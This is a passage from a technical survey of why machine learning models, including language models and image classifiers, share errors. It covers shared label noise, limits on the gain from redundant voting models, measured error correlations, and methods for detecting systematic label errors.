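The bottom row of the first table needs a further term, since two models that use the same data aren't independent even for a single input. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems and may all rely on one faulty source of data. They use the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into a part that remains once the common cause is known and a part that the cause creates. Taking the input x as the cause gives

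Cov(E₁, E₂) = average of Cov(E₁, E₂ | x) + Cov(θ₁(x), θ₂(x))

where E₁ and E₂ are the error indicators. With separate data, the first term is zero. For the nearest-neighbour models that share their data, the covariance is 2.91% in every version of the example, but it comes from different places.

| Source of the covariance | Random flips | 30% of cats, by chance | One kind of cat, always |
|---|---|---|---|
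| both models copied the same chance error | 2.91% | 2.10% | 0 |
| wrong labels are more likely on some inputs | 0 | 0.81% | 2.91% |

Adding the 0.09% expected from independent errors brings the joint failure rate to 3%. Giving the second model its own data eliminates the first row's contribution but leaves the second row's unchanged.

Two nearest-neighbour models share every error from flipped labels only if they always pick the same neighbour. With different distance measures, they would often copy labels from different examples and so share fewer errors from random flips, more like models trained on separate data. Neural networks with different starting weights probably share some of these errors but not all. Nakkiran and Bansal mention that retraining some classifiers on the same data with a new random start had much the same effect as retraining them on new data. They observed this in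 neural networks and decision trees but do not report how many flips two such models share. Training without randomness, as in kernel regression, gives the same model every time on the same data.

Two networks that have memorised the same training set make the same mistakes on its mislabelled photographs, because both give each photograph its recorded wrong label.

Averaging doesn't completely remove the effect of shared label flips when each vote has few neighbours. With two classes and 20% random flips, a majority vote of 15 neighbours is wrong on about 0.4% of inputs, because most of the 15 labels happen to be flipped. Two models that use the same neighbours are wrong on the same inputs. If they used separate data, both would be wrong on only about 0.002% of inputs.

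### Errors from labels, sampling and starting weights

Theories of ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, reach the same result by dividing up a model's error according to its source. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, do this for regression, where a model predicts a number and the measure of error is the squared difference from the true value. Their model resembles a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays at its random starting values. They divide the expected error into a bias and several variances:

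error = B + V_X + V_P + V_Xε + V_PX + V_PXε

The bias B is the error that remains after averaging over every possible dataset and set of starting weights. Each variance comes from one or more of three sources of chance, which are the choice of training inputs (X), the starting weights (P) and the noise in the labels (ε). Label noise has no term of its own because its effect depends on which examples have noisy labels.

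If an engineer draws several datasets, trains models from several starting points on each and averages all the outputs, the variances shrink as follows:

- V_X and V_Xε are divided by the number of datasets.
- V_P is divided by the number of starting points.
- V_PX and V_PXε are divided by both numbers.
- B stays the same.

On average, the product of two models' errors on an input equals the sum of the terms that the models share.

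| What the two models share | Parts of the error in common |
|---|---|
| training data and starting weights | all of them |
| training data only | B, V_X and V_Xε |
| starting weights only | B and V_P |
| neither | B |

A backup model with new starting weights but the same data therefore still shares some of the effect of label noise, V_Xε. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) found the same shared effect in a similar model. When they averaged K models with different starting weights and one dataset, the variance from the starting weights fell as 1/K, but the variance from label noise fell towards a level above zero. Making a single model very wide also removed the variance from the starting weights and left some from the noise.

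Yang and colleagues write the error of an ensemble of E models trained on the same data in a form that applies directly to redundant channels:

ensemble error = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E

C_self is one model's expected squared error, and C_cross is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. If C_self is 10 and C_cross is 4, averaging the predictions of two models gives an expected squared error of 7, and averaging five gives 5.2, but averaging more models can't bring it below 4. C_cross includes both the bias and the errors caused by the shared data, so training from new starting weights can't reduce it.

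All three theories assume that label noise averages to zero at every input. A systematic error doesn't, so it becomes part of the model's bias. Suppose people estimate ages from photographs, and their guesses are scattered but average five years too high for anyone with a beard. With enough data, the scatter averages out, but any model that can recognise a beard will still learn to add the five years, which contributes 25 to its squared error on bearded people. A second model with different data, starting weights and design will add the same five years if it learns from guesses with the same error.

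For classifiers, the decomposition predicts the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. When a model predicts a number, a small shared error changes the prediction slightly, but a small shared change in a classifier's probabilities often leaves its answer the same. With 3% random flips, two averaging classifiers can share some noise in their probabilities and still make no joint mistakes. The theory also applies best to networks whose weights stay near their starting values. In experiments by d'Ascoli and colleagues with five-layer networks on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, the results resembled the theory when the weights stayed near those values and departed from it as the weights moved further.

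### What agreement between two models measures

Without correct labels, an engineer can't count joint failures but can still measure how often two models agree. Nakkiran and Bansal's agreement conjecture concerns two memorising models of the same type, f₁ and f₂, trained on separate data:

P(f₁(x) = y) ≈ P(f₁(x) = f₂(x))

The conjecture predicts that two models agree with each other on new examples about as often as one of them matches the label. Experiments found this approximately true of image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, of kernel methods, and of decision trees on 92 smaller tasks. If two models in a ten-class task are each right half the time and make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, they should agree on about 28% of inputs. The conjecture predicts about 50%.

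When the test labels are correct, this puts a lower limit on joint failure. Two models with error rate p are both right on a share 1 − 2p + J of inputs, where J is the joint failure rate. They also agree on the matching failures, M. Setting total agreement equal to the accuracy, 1 − p, gives

J + M = p

Since M can't exceed J, joint failures must make up at least half of each model's errors. Two models that each err on 10% of inputs would both fail on at least 5% of inputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so most of its shared failures must have other causes, such as photographs that are hard for every model of that type.

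The label y in the conjecture comes from the same process as the training labels, mistakes included. The three versions of the cat example show how much this matters. Their figures are for models that memorise their training labels and are each trained on separate data.

| Wrong labels | Two models agree | Accuracy on newly recorded labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| random flips | 94.1% | 94.1% | 97% |
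| 30% of cats, by chance | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97% |
| one kind of cat, always | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The conjecture holds in every row, but agreement is a good guide only to accuracy on the recorded labels. With chance errors, agreement understates the models' true accuracy. With the systematic error, the models agree on every input and both get a perfect score on a test with newly recorded labels, although they are wrong on 3% of inputs.

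A nearest-neighbour model gives a new input the label of a similar training example. Checking that answer against the input's recorded label compares two outcomes of the same labelling process, and so does comparing the answers of two such models, which is why the two quantities should be close. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for these models on the condition that two kinds of pair are statistically similar: a new input with its nearest training example, and the nearest examples to a new input in two separate datasets. The mechanism for other models is still unknown. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 networks on different samples of CIFAR-10 and counted how many classified each test photograph correctly. The results did not fit one possible explanation, that photographs are either easy, so that every network gets them right, or hard, so that every network guesses.

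The conjecture also holds only on average. For a kernel method trained on 1,000 photographs, the overall rate at which two models agreed was within 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. For single photographs, the chance that two models agreed differed from the chance that one was right by an average of 13 points. Agreement on a particular input is therefore much less informative about accuracy than the overall agreement rate.

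### The floor on redundancy

Adding more models and taking a vote removes errors only where most models are right. Eckhardt and Lee showed that, as the number of versions grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all possible versions fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. In one of their examples, no number of versions could bring the failure rate below 5 in a million. In another, seven versions did better than any larger number, because adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on inputs where most versions fail. If 60% of versions are wrong on an input, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time.

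For models that memorise separate data, θ(x) is the share of labels for x that are wrong, so with two classes these inputs are the reversal region. With more classes, the same limit applies when the most common answer wins the vote. If annotators mislabel 30% of cats by chance, a vote of 15 memorising models reduces the error rate from 3% of inputs to about 0.5%, and a larger vote reduces it further. If annotators always mislabel one kind of cat, the error rate stays at 3%.

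A small reversal region is enough to undo most of the benefit of a second channel. Suppose each of two channels is wrong on 1% of inputs. A tenth of those errors, or 0.1% of all inputs, lie in a reversal region where both channels have learned the wrong label. Each channel's remaining errors, 0.9% of all inputs, occur independently on the other 99.9%. The joint failure rate is then

0.001 + 0.999 × (0.009/0.999)² ≈ 0.00108

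or about 0.108%. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected 0.01%. In a million inputs, the channels fail together about 1,080 times instead of 100, and at least 1,000 of those are matching failures. The correlation is only about 0.1.

After that, adding channels or improving them outside the region makes little difference. If better training removed half of the errors there, the joint failure rate would fall only to 0.102%. The next table shows how often most of the channels are wrong.

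| Channels | All errors independent | With a shared region of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

A test can miss the floor completely if its labels come from the same process as the training labels. Suppose the process always mislabels inputs in the shared region and labels everything else correctly. Both channels then match the wrong labels inside the region, and their answers there are scored as correct. The measured error rate is 0.9% for each channel, and the measured joint failure rate is 0.008%, about a thirteenth of the true joint rate.

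## How often trained models make the same mistakes

Engineers can estimate how often two models will fail together if they know which labels are wrong. They usually don't, so researchers have counted shared mistakes directly in hundreds of language models and dozens of image classifiers. Almost every pair shares more mistakes than chance would produce. Hard inputs account for much of the overlap among image classifiers. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the overlap comes from wrong training labels, and wrong labels in a test set can make the count misleading.

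### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the share of questions both got wrong on which they gave the same wrong answer.

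| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than the random rate. A Google model and a model from the company Writer both failed on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

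This measure doesn't show how often two models give the same wrong answer. According to figures that Gorbett and colleagues quote from the same study, this happened on 17.7% of Hugging Face questions and 9.2% of Helm questions. Hugging Face pairs agreed less often than Helm pairs when both models were wrong, but their models were both wrong far more often.

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate which characteristics of two models go with matching answers. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where that information was available. More accurate models also matched more often. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different developers match 60% of the time, rising to 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate.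 On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds only 5 points.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the error correlation itself. Nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the correct one. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

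effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 models and ρ = 0.39, the effective number of independent models is about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

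### Pairing models from different families

In Kohli's panel, pairing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for mixed pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all mixed.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea on 15 models with downloadable weights, drawn from five families and ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. The models judged true and false claims from five datasets, and the researchers counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. The table gives results for two kinds of linear probe, which classify claims as true or false from a model's internal activity. A mass-mean probe compares the average activity for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a boundary between them.

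| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Joint failures, same family | Joint failures, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both models failed. Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint failure rate. The other half is the product of the two models' error rates, which is how often both would fail if their errors were independent.

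The mixed pairs were also at a disadvantage, because two families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Leaving out those two models made little difference, with joint failures at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them for mass-mean probes, and 8.4% in both cases for logistic probes. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing its families.

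The models' own yes-or-no answers failed together more often, on 30% of false claims. Much of this came from a shared tendency to answer "yes". When the researchers adjusted each model to answer "yes" only as often as its mass-mean probe did, the figure fell to 13%.

### Image classifiers and hard photographs

Studies of image classifiers often use a measure called error consistency. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2020), it takes account of the inputs that two classifiers both get right as well as those they both get wrong. If c is the share of inputs in these two groups, and e is the share expected from independent errors, then

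κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

κ is 0 when two classifiers' errors are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same inputs. If their error rates are equal, κ is the same as the correlation between their errors. κ does not measure whether the classifiers give the same wrong answer.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained variants of one network on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the order of the images. In one test, they trained the networks on separate sets of images. Error consistency (κ) was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Each network misclassified about 31% of the validation images, so at this κ two networks would both be wrong on about 25% of images, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

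Thirteen of these networks were all correct on 48% of the images and all wrong on another 14%. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every image, they would have been all correct on fewer than 1% of images and all wrong on almost none. Eleven much more varied models showed a similar pattern, even though one had learned from captions instead of class labels.

When the researchers removed the images that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong, many pairs had an error consistency close to zero. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which errors are correlated because some inputs are harder than others. Part of the drop comes from the selection itself, though. With three networks, for example, removing the images that all three get right or all three get wrong leaves only images on which two of the three pairs differ. The effect is weaker with eleven or thirteen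 networks.

Given a pair of images, people could tell with 81% accuracy which one networks get wrong. The images that networks get wrong tended to contain several kinds of object or show something in an unusual way.

### Hard inputs, design, pretraining or labels

Two models could fail on the same inputs because those inputs are hard, the models have similar designs, they share pretraining, or they learned from the same wrong labels. These studies separate some of these causes better than others.

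Network design had little effect on how often models made the same mistakes in Meding and colleagues' experiments, but their networks were mostly variations on one type. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) compared more distinct types in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, training them all on the same 2,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, and so did two methods that combine many decision trees. But the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other types, so sharing labels wasn't enough to produce a strong correlation. However, CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, and the estimates are rough because there were only 500 test photographs.

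The effect of shared pretraining is harder to isolate. Li, Sarna and Lin fine-tuned several pretrained models for different tasks and found that average error rates on those tasks tended to rise and fall together across the pretrained models. This suggests that a good starting model is good for many tasks, but it doesn't show that two models with the same starting point fail on the same inputs. Kim and colleagues' regression compares errors on the same questions, but models with the same developer or architecture may also share training data, and the regression can't separate the effects of these factors.

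Kohli tried to remove the effect of hard inputs by grouping the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained 7% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voting with three groups, and 14% with ten. But human disagreement is only a rough measure of what models find hard, because every model can get an item wrong that people find easy.

Two studies tested whether models shared errors because they had learned from the same labelled examples. Meding and colleagues found that networks with no training images in common were about as consistent with each other as networks that shared them. Gorbett and colleagues fitted paired probes on separate halves of the labelled claims. The error correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and didn't fall for mass-mean probes, while joint failures stayed the same. Random label errors learned from shared examples therefore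 can't be the main cause in either study. Systematic label errors could still be the main cause, because both halves of the data came from the same labelling process.

Models also share many errors on tests with few wrong labels, so wrong test labels are not needed to produce a large overlap. On curated statements that Gorbett and colleagues describe as nearly noise-free, the error correlation was 0.36 for mass-mean probes and 0.28 for the models' own answers. In Kohli's study, the items on which at least 80% of annotators agreed gave 2.7 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Meding and colleagues also found high error consistency on an artificial dataset they generated.

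Wrong training labels may contribute more to shared mistakes than these results suggest, because the usual test on ImageNet counts a repeated label error as correct when the validation label contains the same error. The 2026 relabelling of ImageNet allows a rough estimate of the errors this test misses. EfficientNetV2-XL repeated 7 percentage points more of the rejected labels than SigLIP 2, which hadn't trained on ImageNet's labels. If the training labels caused the whole difference, they added errors on about 0.7% of all images. Other networks trained on ImageNet would probably share many of these errors.

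### An experiment that changes only the labels

A brief search found no experiment that changes only the training labels between two networks and compares their mistakes on new inputs. The two closest studies look at how networks learn their training examples instead.

*The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) tracks several networks trained on the same noisy labels, counting after each pass through the data how many networks had learned each label. For wrong labels, the counts were close to a binomial distribution, the pattern that independent coin tosses would give. For correct labels, they were far from it. The networks therefore memorised wrong labels largely independently. If two networks stop training when each has memorised a fifth of the wrong labels, both will have memorised only about 4% of the wrong labels. If they train until they have memorised every wrong label, the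 overlap is complete.

The other study, *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021), trained five networks on either the true labels or randomised ones. It measured agreement as the number of images that all five classified correctly, divided by the number that at least one did. Agreement grew more slowly with randomised labels, but so did accuracy, and this measure depends heavily on accuracy. Five independent networks would score 3% if each were right half the time and 59% if each were right 90% of the time.

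A direct test would be to train many pairs of networks with the same design on the same images, each from its own starting weights. Only the labels would differ between the conditions in the table.

| First network's labels | Second network's labels | Sources of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | hard images and the shared design |
| random flips | the same flips | the same, plus copied chance errors |
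| random flips | new flips at the same rate | the same, without copying |
| one systematic error | the same systematic error | hard images, design and the shared labelling mistake |
| one systematic error | a different one, equally common | hard images, design and two separate mistakes |

The researchers would test all the networks on new images with carefully checked labels. The difference between the second and third rows would give the effect of copying the same flips, and the difference between the last two rows would give the effect of sharing a systematic error. The networks' error rates should be similar in the conditions being compared, since joint failures also depend on those rates.

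For networks that average their labels, theory predicts that sharing a systematic error increases joint failures, while random flips make little difference, whether the networks share them or not. If annotators always mislabel a recognisable group that makes up 3% of images, the joint failure rate should be about 3 percentage points higher when both networks learn that error than when they learn errors about different groups. Repeating the experiment with networks that have memorised their labels would show how much copying labels adds to joint failures. To test real human mistakes, the researchers could draw two separate labellings from the human labels in CIFAR10-H.

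### How wrong test labels distort the count

Wrong test labels can raise or lower the number of joint failures measured between two models. When the recorded label is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as failing together, while two that both repeat the label error are counted as correct.

Suppose two models are tested on 10,000 inputs, 200 of which have wrong labels. Compared with the true answers, each model is wrong on 300 inputs, including 60 that both get wrong. Both models give the right answer on 150 of the mislabeled inputs and repeat the label error on the other 50.

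| Inputs | Real joint failures | Counted joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| wrong label, both models right | 0 | 150 |
| wrong label, both models repeat it | 50 | 0 |
| correct label, both models wrong | 10 | 10 |
| total | 60 | 160 |

The measured joint failure rate is 1.6% instead of the true 0.6%, and the measured error correlation is 0.38 instead of 0.18. Only 10 of the 160 counted failures are real, and the count misses 50 of the 60 real ones. A plausible total can be just as misleading. If the first row had 50 inputs instead of 150, the count would be the correct 60, but only 10 of those failures would be real.

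This problem is worse for strong models, because they make fewer real errors relative to false ones. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the share of questions in four popular tests that are mislabelled or badly written is larger than the share that leading models reportedly get wrong. The models must then have matched the recorded answer on some of the faulty questions. Such a match doesn't always repeat a mistake, because a badly written question can still have a sensible recorded answer.

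Wrong answer keys could also explain part of why Kim and colleagues found that agreement rises with accuracy. Suppose that any two models give the same wrong answer on 40% of the questions they both truly get wrong. Suppose also that on a further 2% of questions the key is wrong and both models are right, so they are marked as making the same mistake. A weak pair that truly fails together on 30% of questions would then appear to agree on 44% of its joint failures, while a strong pair that truly fails together on 5% would appear to agree on 57%.

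But faulty questions can't explain all of the matching answers. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam collection behind both leaderboards, are faulty. Even if every one of these produced a false matching failure, pairs of models would still have real matching failures on about 3% of Helm questions and 11% of Hugging Face questions. This assumes that the leaderboards' selections from MMLU have a similar share of faulty questions.

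Mistakes in human ratings can make models' errors look more correlated than they are. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, and they subtracted human ratings to get each model's error. The errors of two models had an average correlation of about 0.65. But any mistake in a human rating shifts both models' apparent errors in the same direction. If the human ratings had errors as large as the models' own, two models with unrelated errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

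Grading models against another model's answers marks the mistakes they share as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge in this way on HELM, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues found a partial check for shared mistakes that doesn't depend on the recorded labels. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both claims share a mistake. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, depending on the dataset, and the check could prove that at least 2% to 11%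 were false. The check misses shared mistakes when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It also fails if the two claims aren't really opposites.

### Why shared label errors matter less for rankings

A wrong test label affects every model that takes the test, so it distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts the count of joint failures. Let w be the share of wrong labels, a a model's accuracy on correctly labelled items, and b how often it gives the recorded wrong answer on the others. Then

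measured accuracy = (1 − w)·a + w·b

and the measured gap between two models is

(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂) + w(b₁ − b₂)

If both models give the recorded wrong answers equally often, the last term is zero, so the gap shrinks slightly but the order stays the same. For example, with 15% wrong labels, a 6-point lead becomes 5.1 points. To overtake the leader, the weaker model would have to give the recorded wrong answers 34 percentage points more often.

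Chambon and colleagues tested this on BigO(Bench), in which language models predict how a program's running time or memory use grows with its input. The labels come from a measuring program, and human annotators agreed with 84% of the time labels and 82% of the memory labels. The researchers changed up to 15% of the labels, some at random and others to the next slower or faster rate of growth, and then rescored the models.

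| Task | Changed labels | Relative change in scores | Pairs of models that swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | random | −14.3% to −13.7% | 0 of 45 |
| time | one step slower | −13.3% to −12.3% | 0 of 45 |
| time | one step faster | −13.5% to −11.4% | 2 of 45 |
| memory | random | −11.2% to −8.9% | 0 of 66 |
| memory | one step slower | −12.9% to −11.4% | 3 of 66 |
| memory | one step faster | −6.7% to +5.0% | 9 of 66 |

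In five of the six tests, all the models lost nearly the same proportion of their scores. In the other test, shown in the last row, some models gained. These models must have given the new wrong answers more often than the original answers on the items that changed, so b differed between models.

In another task, the models wrote programs, and the measuring program could make a different mistake on each one. Errors therefore did not affect all models alike, but they largely averaged out over the many problems. Even with a target error rate of 15%, no more than 3 of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

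These tests added errors to labels that already contained some, so they can't show whether correcting the original errors would change the ranking. Chambon and colleagues also point out that none of the models they compared had trained on BigO(Bench)'s labels. A model that has learned a test's label errors has a higher b, which may have happened in Northcutt and colleagues' ImageNet ranking.

Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that one reward model, a type of model that scores chatbot replies, agreed with the labels that Land's method had flagged as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land suggests that the model had been exposed to the test data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the test. If 10% of a test's labels were wrong, that difference alone would raise the model's score by 4 points relative to the others.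 Land also warns that new tests often copy labels from older ones and that some of these errors reach the training data of reward models, so models from separate developers can learn the same mistakes.

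## Finding and correcting systematic label errors

Most methods for finding wrong labels look for examples that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. This works for scattered errors, but a systematic error is part of the pattern. A model trained on the labels tends to reproduce the error, so a search that relies on the model misses it. Finding such an error usually takes information from outside the original labelling process, such as an expert's judgement or a later test result.

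### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method that later flagged suspected errors in ImageNet and nine other datasets. It has four steps:

1. Split the dataset into four parts, train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth. Repeat this for each part. Every example then has class probabilities from a model that never saw its label and so can't have memorised it.
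2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold. Classes on which the model is overconfident get higher thresholds.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several, use the most probable class, and if it reaches none, leave the example out. Count the results in a table of recorded labels against estimated true classes, and scale each row to the number of examples with that label. The entries off the diagonal estimate the number of errors.
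4. Compute each example's margin, which is the probability of its recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. If the table implies 300 errors, flag the 300 examples with the lowest margins.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and annotators labelled 300 of the cats "dog". The next table compares random errors with an error that always affects one recognisable kind of cat. It assumes that the model's probabilities match how often annotators use each label for animals of the same kind.

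| | 300 cats, by chance | One kind of cat, always |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog" for a mislabelled cat | 0.3 | 1 |
| Threshold for "cat" | 0.70 | 1 |
| Threshold for "dog" | 0.84 | 1 |
| Margin of the wrong labels | −0.4 | 1 |
| Lowest margin of a right label | 0.4 | 1 |
| Errors found | 300 | 0 |

With chance errors, the model gives every cat a 0.7 probability of being a cat, so the 300 cats labelled "dog" stand out. With the systematic error, it predicts "dog" for the affected cats with full confidence. Splitting the data doesn't help, because all four parts contain the same mistake. A simpler model that couldn't distinguish these cats from the others would give them all a 0.7 probability again, and all 300 errors would stand out, so repeating the search with such a model may help.

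The method can also fail when annotators are wrong most of the time but not always. If they mislabel 60% of the affected cats, 180 have wrong labels and 120 have right ones. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, which reaches neither threshold, so the table shows no errors. A simpler rule, flagging every label that differs from the model's best guess, would do worse because it would flag the 120 right labels and none of the wrong ones.

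Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors if the noise is class-conditional (the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class), each class receives its own label more often than any other class does, and the model's probabilities fall on the correct side of the thresholds. The first condition fails when annotators treat one kind of cat differently from other cats, so the guarantees don't cover such cases.

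The table of counts can still reveal faults in the class list. In ImageNet, it gave an estimate of 645 missile images labelled as the broader class "projectile". Individual flags need a human check, though, because about half of the flagged labels in the ten test sets were right. Northcutt and colleagues found unusual views among these, such as an aeroplane photographed from its own cockpit. Deleting every flagged example would remove rare cases that a model needs to learn.

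### Searching a model that has memorised its labels

Li and colleagues' method for finding label errors needs only the finished model, whereas confident learning took four extra training runs in their comparison. For each training example, they compute the gradient for the recorded label and discard its size, keeping only the pattern of which weights would change most. They average these patterns over each recorded class and find the other class whose average is closest. Then they recompute the pattern using that class's label and flag the example if the new label fits better.

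After the model had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, this label-swap audit found 31–72% of them, depending on the dataset, and 94–98% of its flags were correct. Comparing the model's predictions with the labels found at most 7% of them. On average, confident learning estimated the number of errors at 93% of the true number, compared with 74% for the audit, but fewer of its flags were correct (85% against 94%). It also took about 23 minutes, while the audit took 14 seconds.

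The audit misses most errors between similar classes. In CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels, it found 54% of the errors between classes in different broad groups but only 28% of those between classes in the same group. On photographs of 1,000 species, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species and 49% of those they had changed to a related one. The audit also computes its class averages from the recorded labels, so the average would be a misleading standard for a class that consists mostly of wrong examples, like ImageNet's "black-footed ferret".

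### Training two networks together

Other methods try to avoid learning wrong labels. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, point out that late in ordinary training, a good network rarely disagrees with right labels, so most of the remaining corrections come from wrong ones. They train two networks from different random starting weights and update them only on examples where the two predictions differ. The recorded label plays no part in choosing these examples, so wrong labels don't take up a growing share of the updates.

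If the networks start out identical, they never disagree, so they never learn. In a reversal region, once both networks have learned to call a kind of cat a dog, training skips those cats, including any with the right label. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove a limit on the expected number of updates, but only for a simple linear classifier and randomly flipped labels. They also show that random starting weights can leave an error of at least 12.5% on some data with no wrong labels. Training both networks normally for a while first works better.

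The main test used photographs of faces that an online service had labelled male or female from the people's first names. The service would repeat its mistake for everyone with the same name. But a face doesn't show the name, so a network can't easily learn which faces have wrong labels, and these errors probably act much like random ones.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) relies on the tendency of networks to fit correct labels first. It trains two networks, each on the examples in a batch for which the other has the smallest loss, a measure of how badly a prediction fits the label. Training starts with the whole batch and, over the first ten passes through the data, reduces the selection to the estimated share of correct labels. Han and colleagues expect the two networks to filter out different errors, so that one network's selection mistakes don't feed straight back into its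 own training.

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. With pair errors, all the mislabeled examples from a given class get the same wrong label. Loss correction, discussed below, used a transition matrix estimated from the noisy data.

| Method | 20% random flips | 50% random flips | 45% pair errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 76.3% | 48.9% | 49.5% |
| Decoupling | 80.4% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
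| Co-teaching | 82.3% | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| loss correction | 84.6% | 59.8% | 6.6% |

In all three tests, the right label was still the most common one for each class. In a reversal region, both networks learn the wrong label early. The wrong labels then have small losses and the right ones large losses, so the program keeps the wrong labels and discards the right ones. Different starting weights don't prevent this, because both networks learn from the same labels.

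Co-teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods that sort examples by loss, both failed on some of the datasets Islam and colleagues made by damaging inputs. Unlike Co-teaching, DivideMix keeps the suspicious examples and treats them as unlabelled. Both methods train two networks, but engineers should not assume the networks are independent, since each influences what the other learns.

### Repeated labels and new information

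Asking several people to label each example removes random errors quickly. If three annotators each make independent errors on 10% of examples in a two-class task, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. An error that all three share stays in the data. Suppose that every annotator misreads the same 1% of examples and makes random errors on 10% of the rest.

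| Annotators | Random errors only | With a shared error on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

With nine annotators, over 90% of the remaining wrong labels are systematic errors that all nine agree on, so agreement between annotators can't show that a label is right.

To remove the last 1%, engineers need a check that doesn't repeat the annotators' mistake. A biopsy can show whether a scan contained a tumour. A second sensor on a car may show that an object labelled "signpost" in a photograph was moving. An expert can tell a domestic ferret from a black-footed one, but ImageNet has no class for domestic ferrets, so somebody would also have to revise the class list. If a mistaken guideline caused the errors, rewriting it will help more than asking more people to follow it. Even experts may repeat an error if they see only the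 same blurred photograph or know the first annotator's answer.

The threshold correction from *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* needs only a small set of expert labels and can also be used to clean a much larger dataset. On chest X-rays that may show pneumonia, the method relabels only images that fall outside a safety margin around the corrected threshold, which allows for errors in the estimates. For the uncertain images inside the margin, either experts label the most informative ones or the method assigns provisional labels that preserve the uncertainty.

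### How many examples to audit

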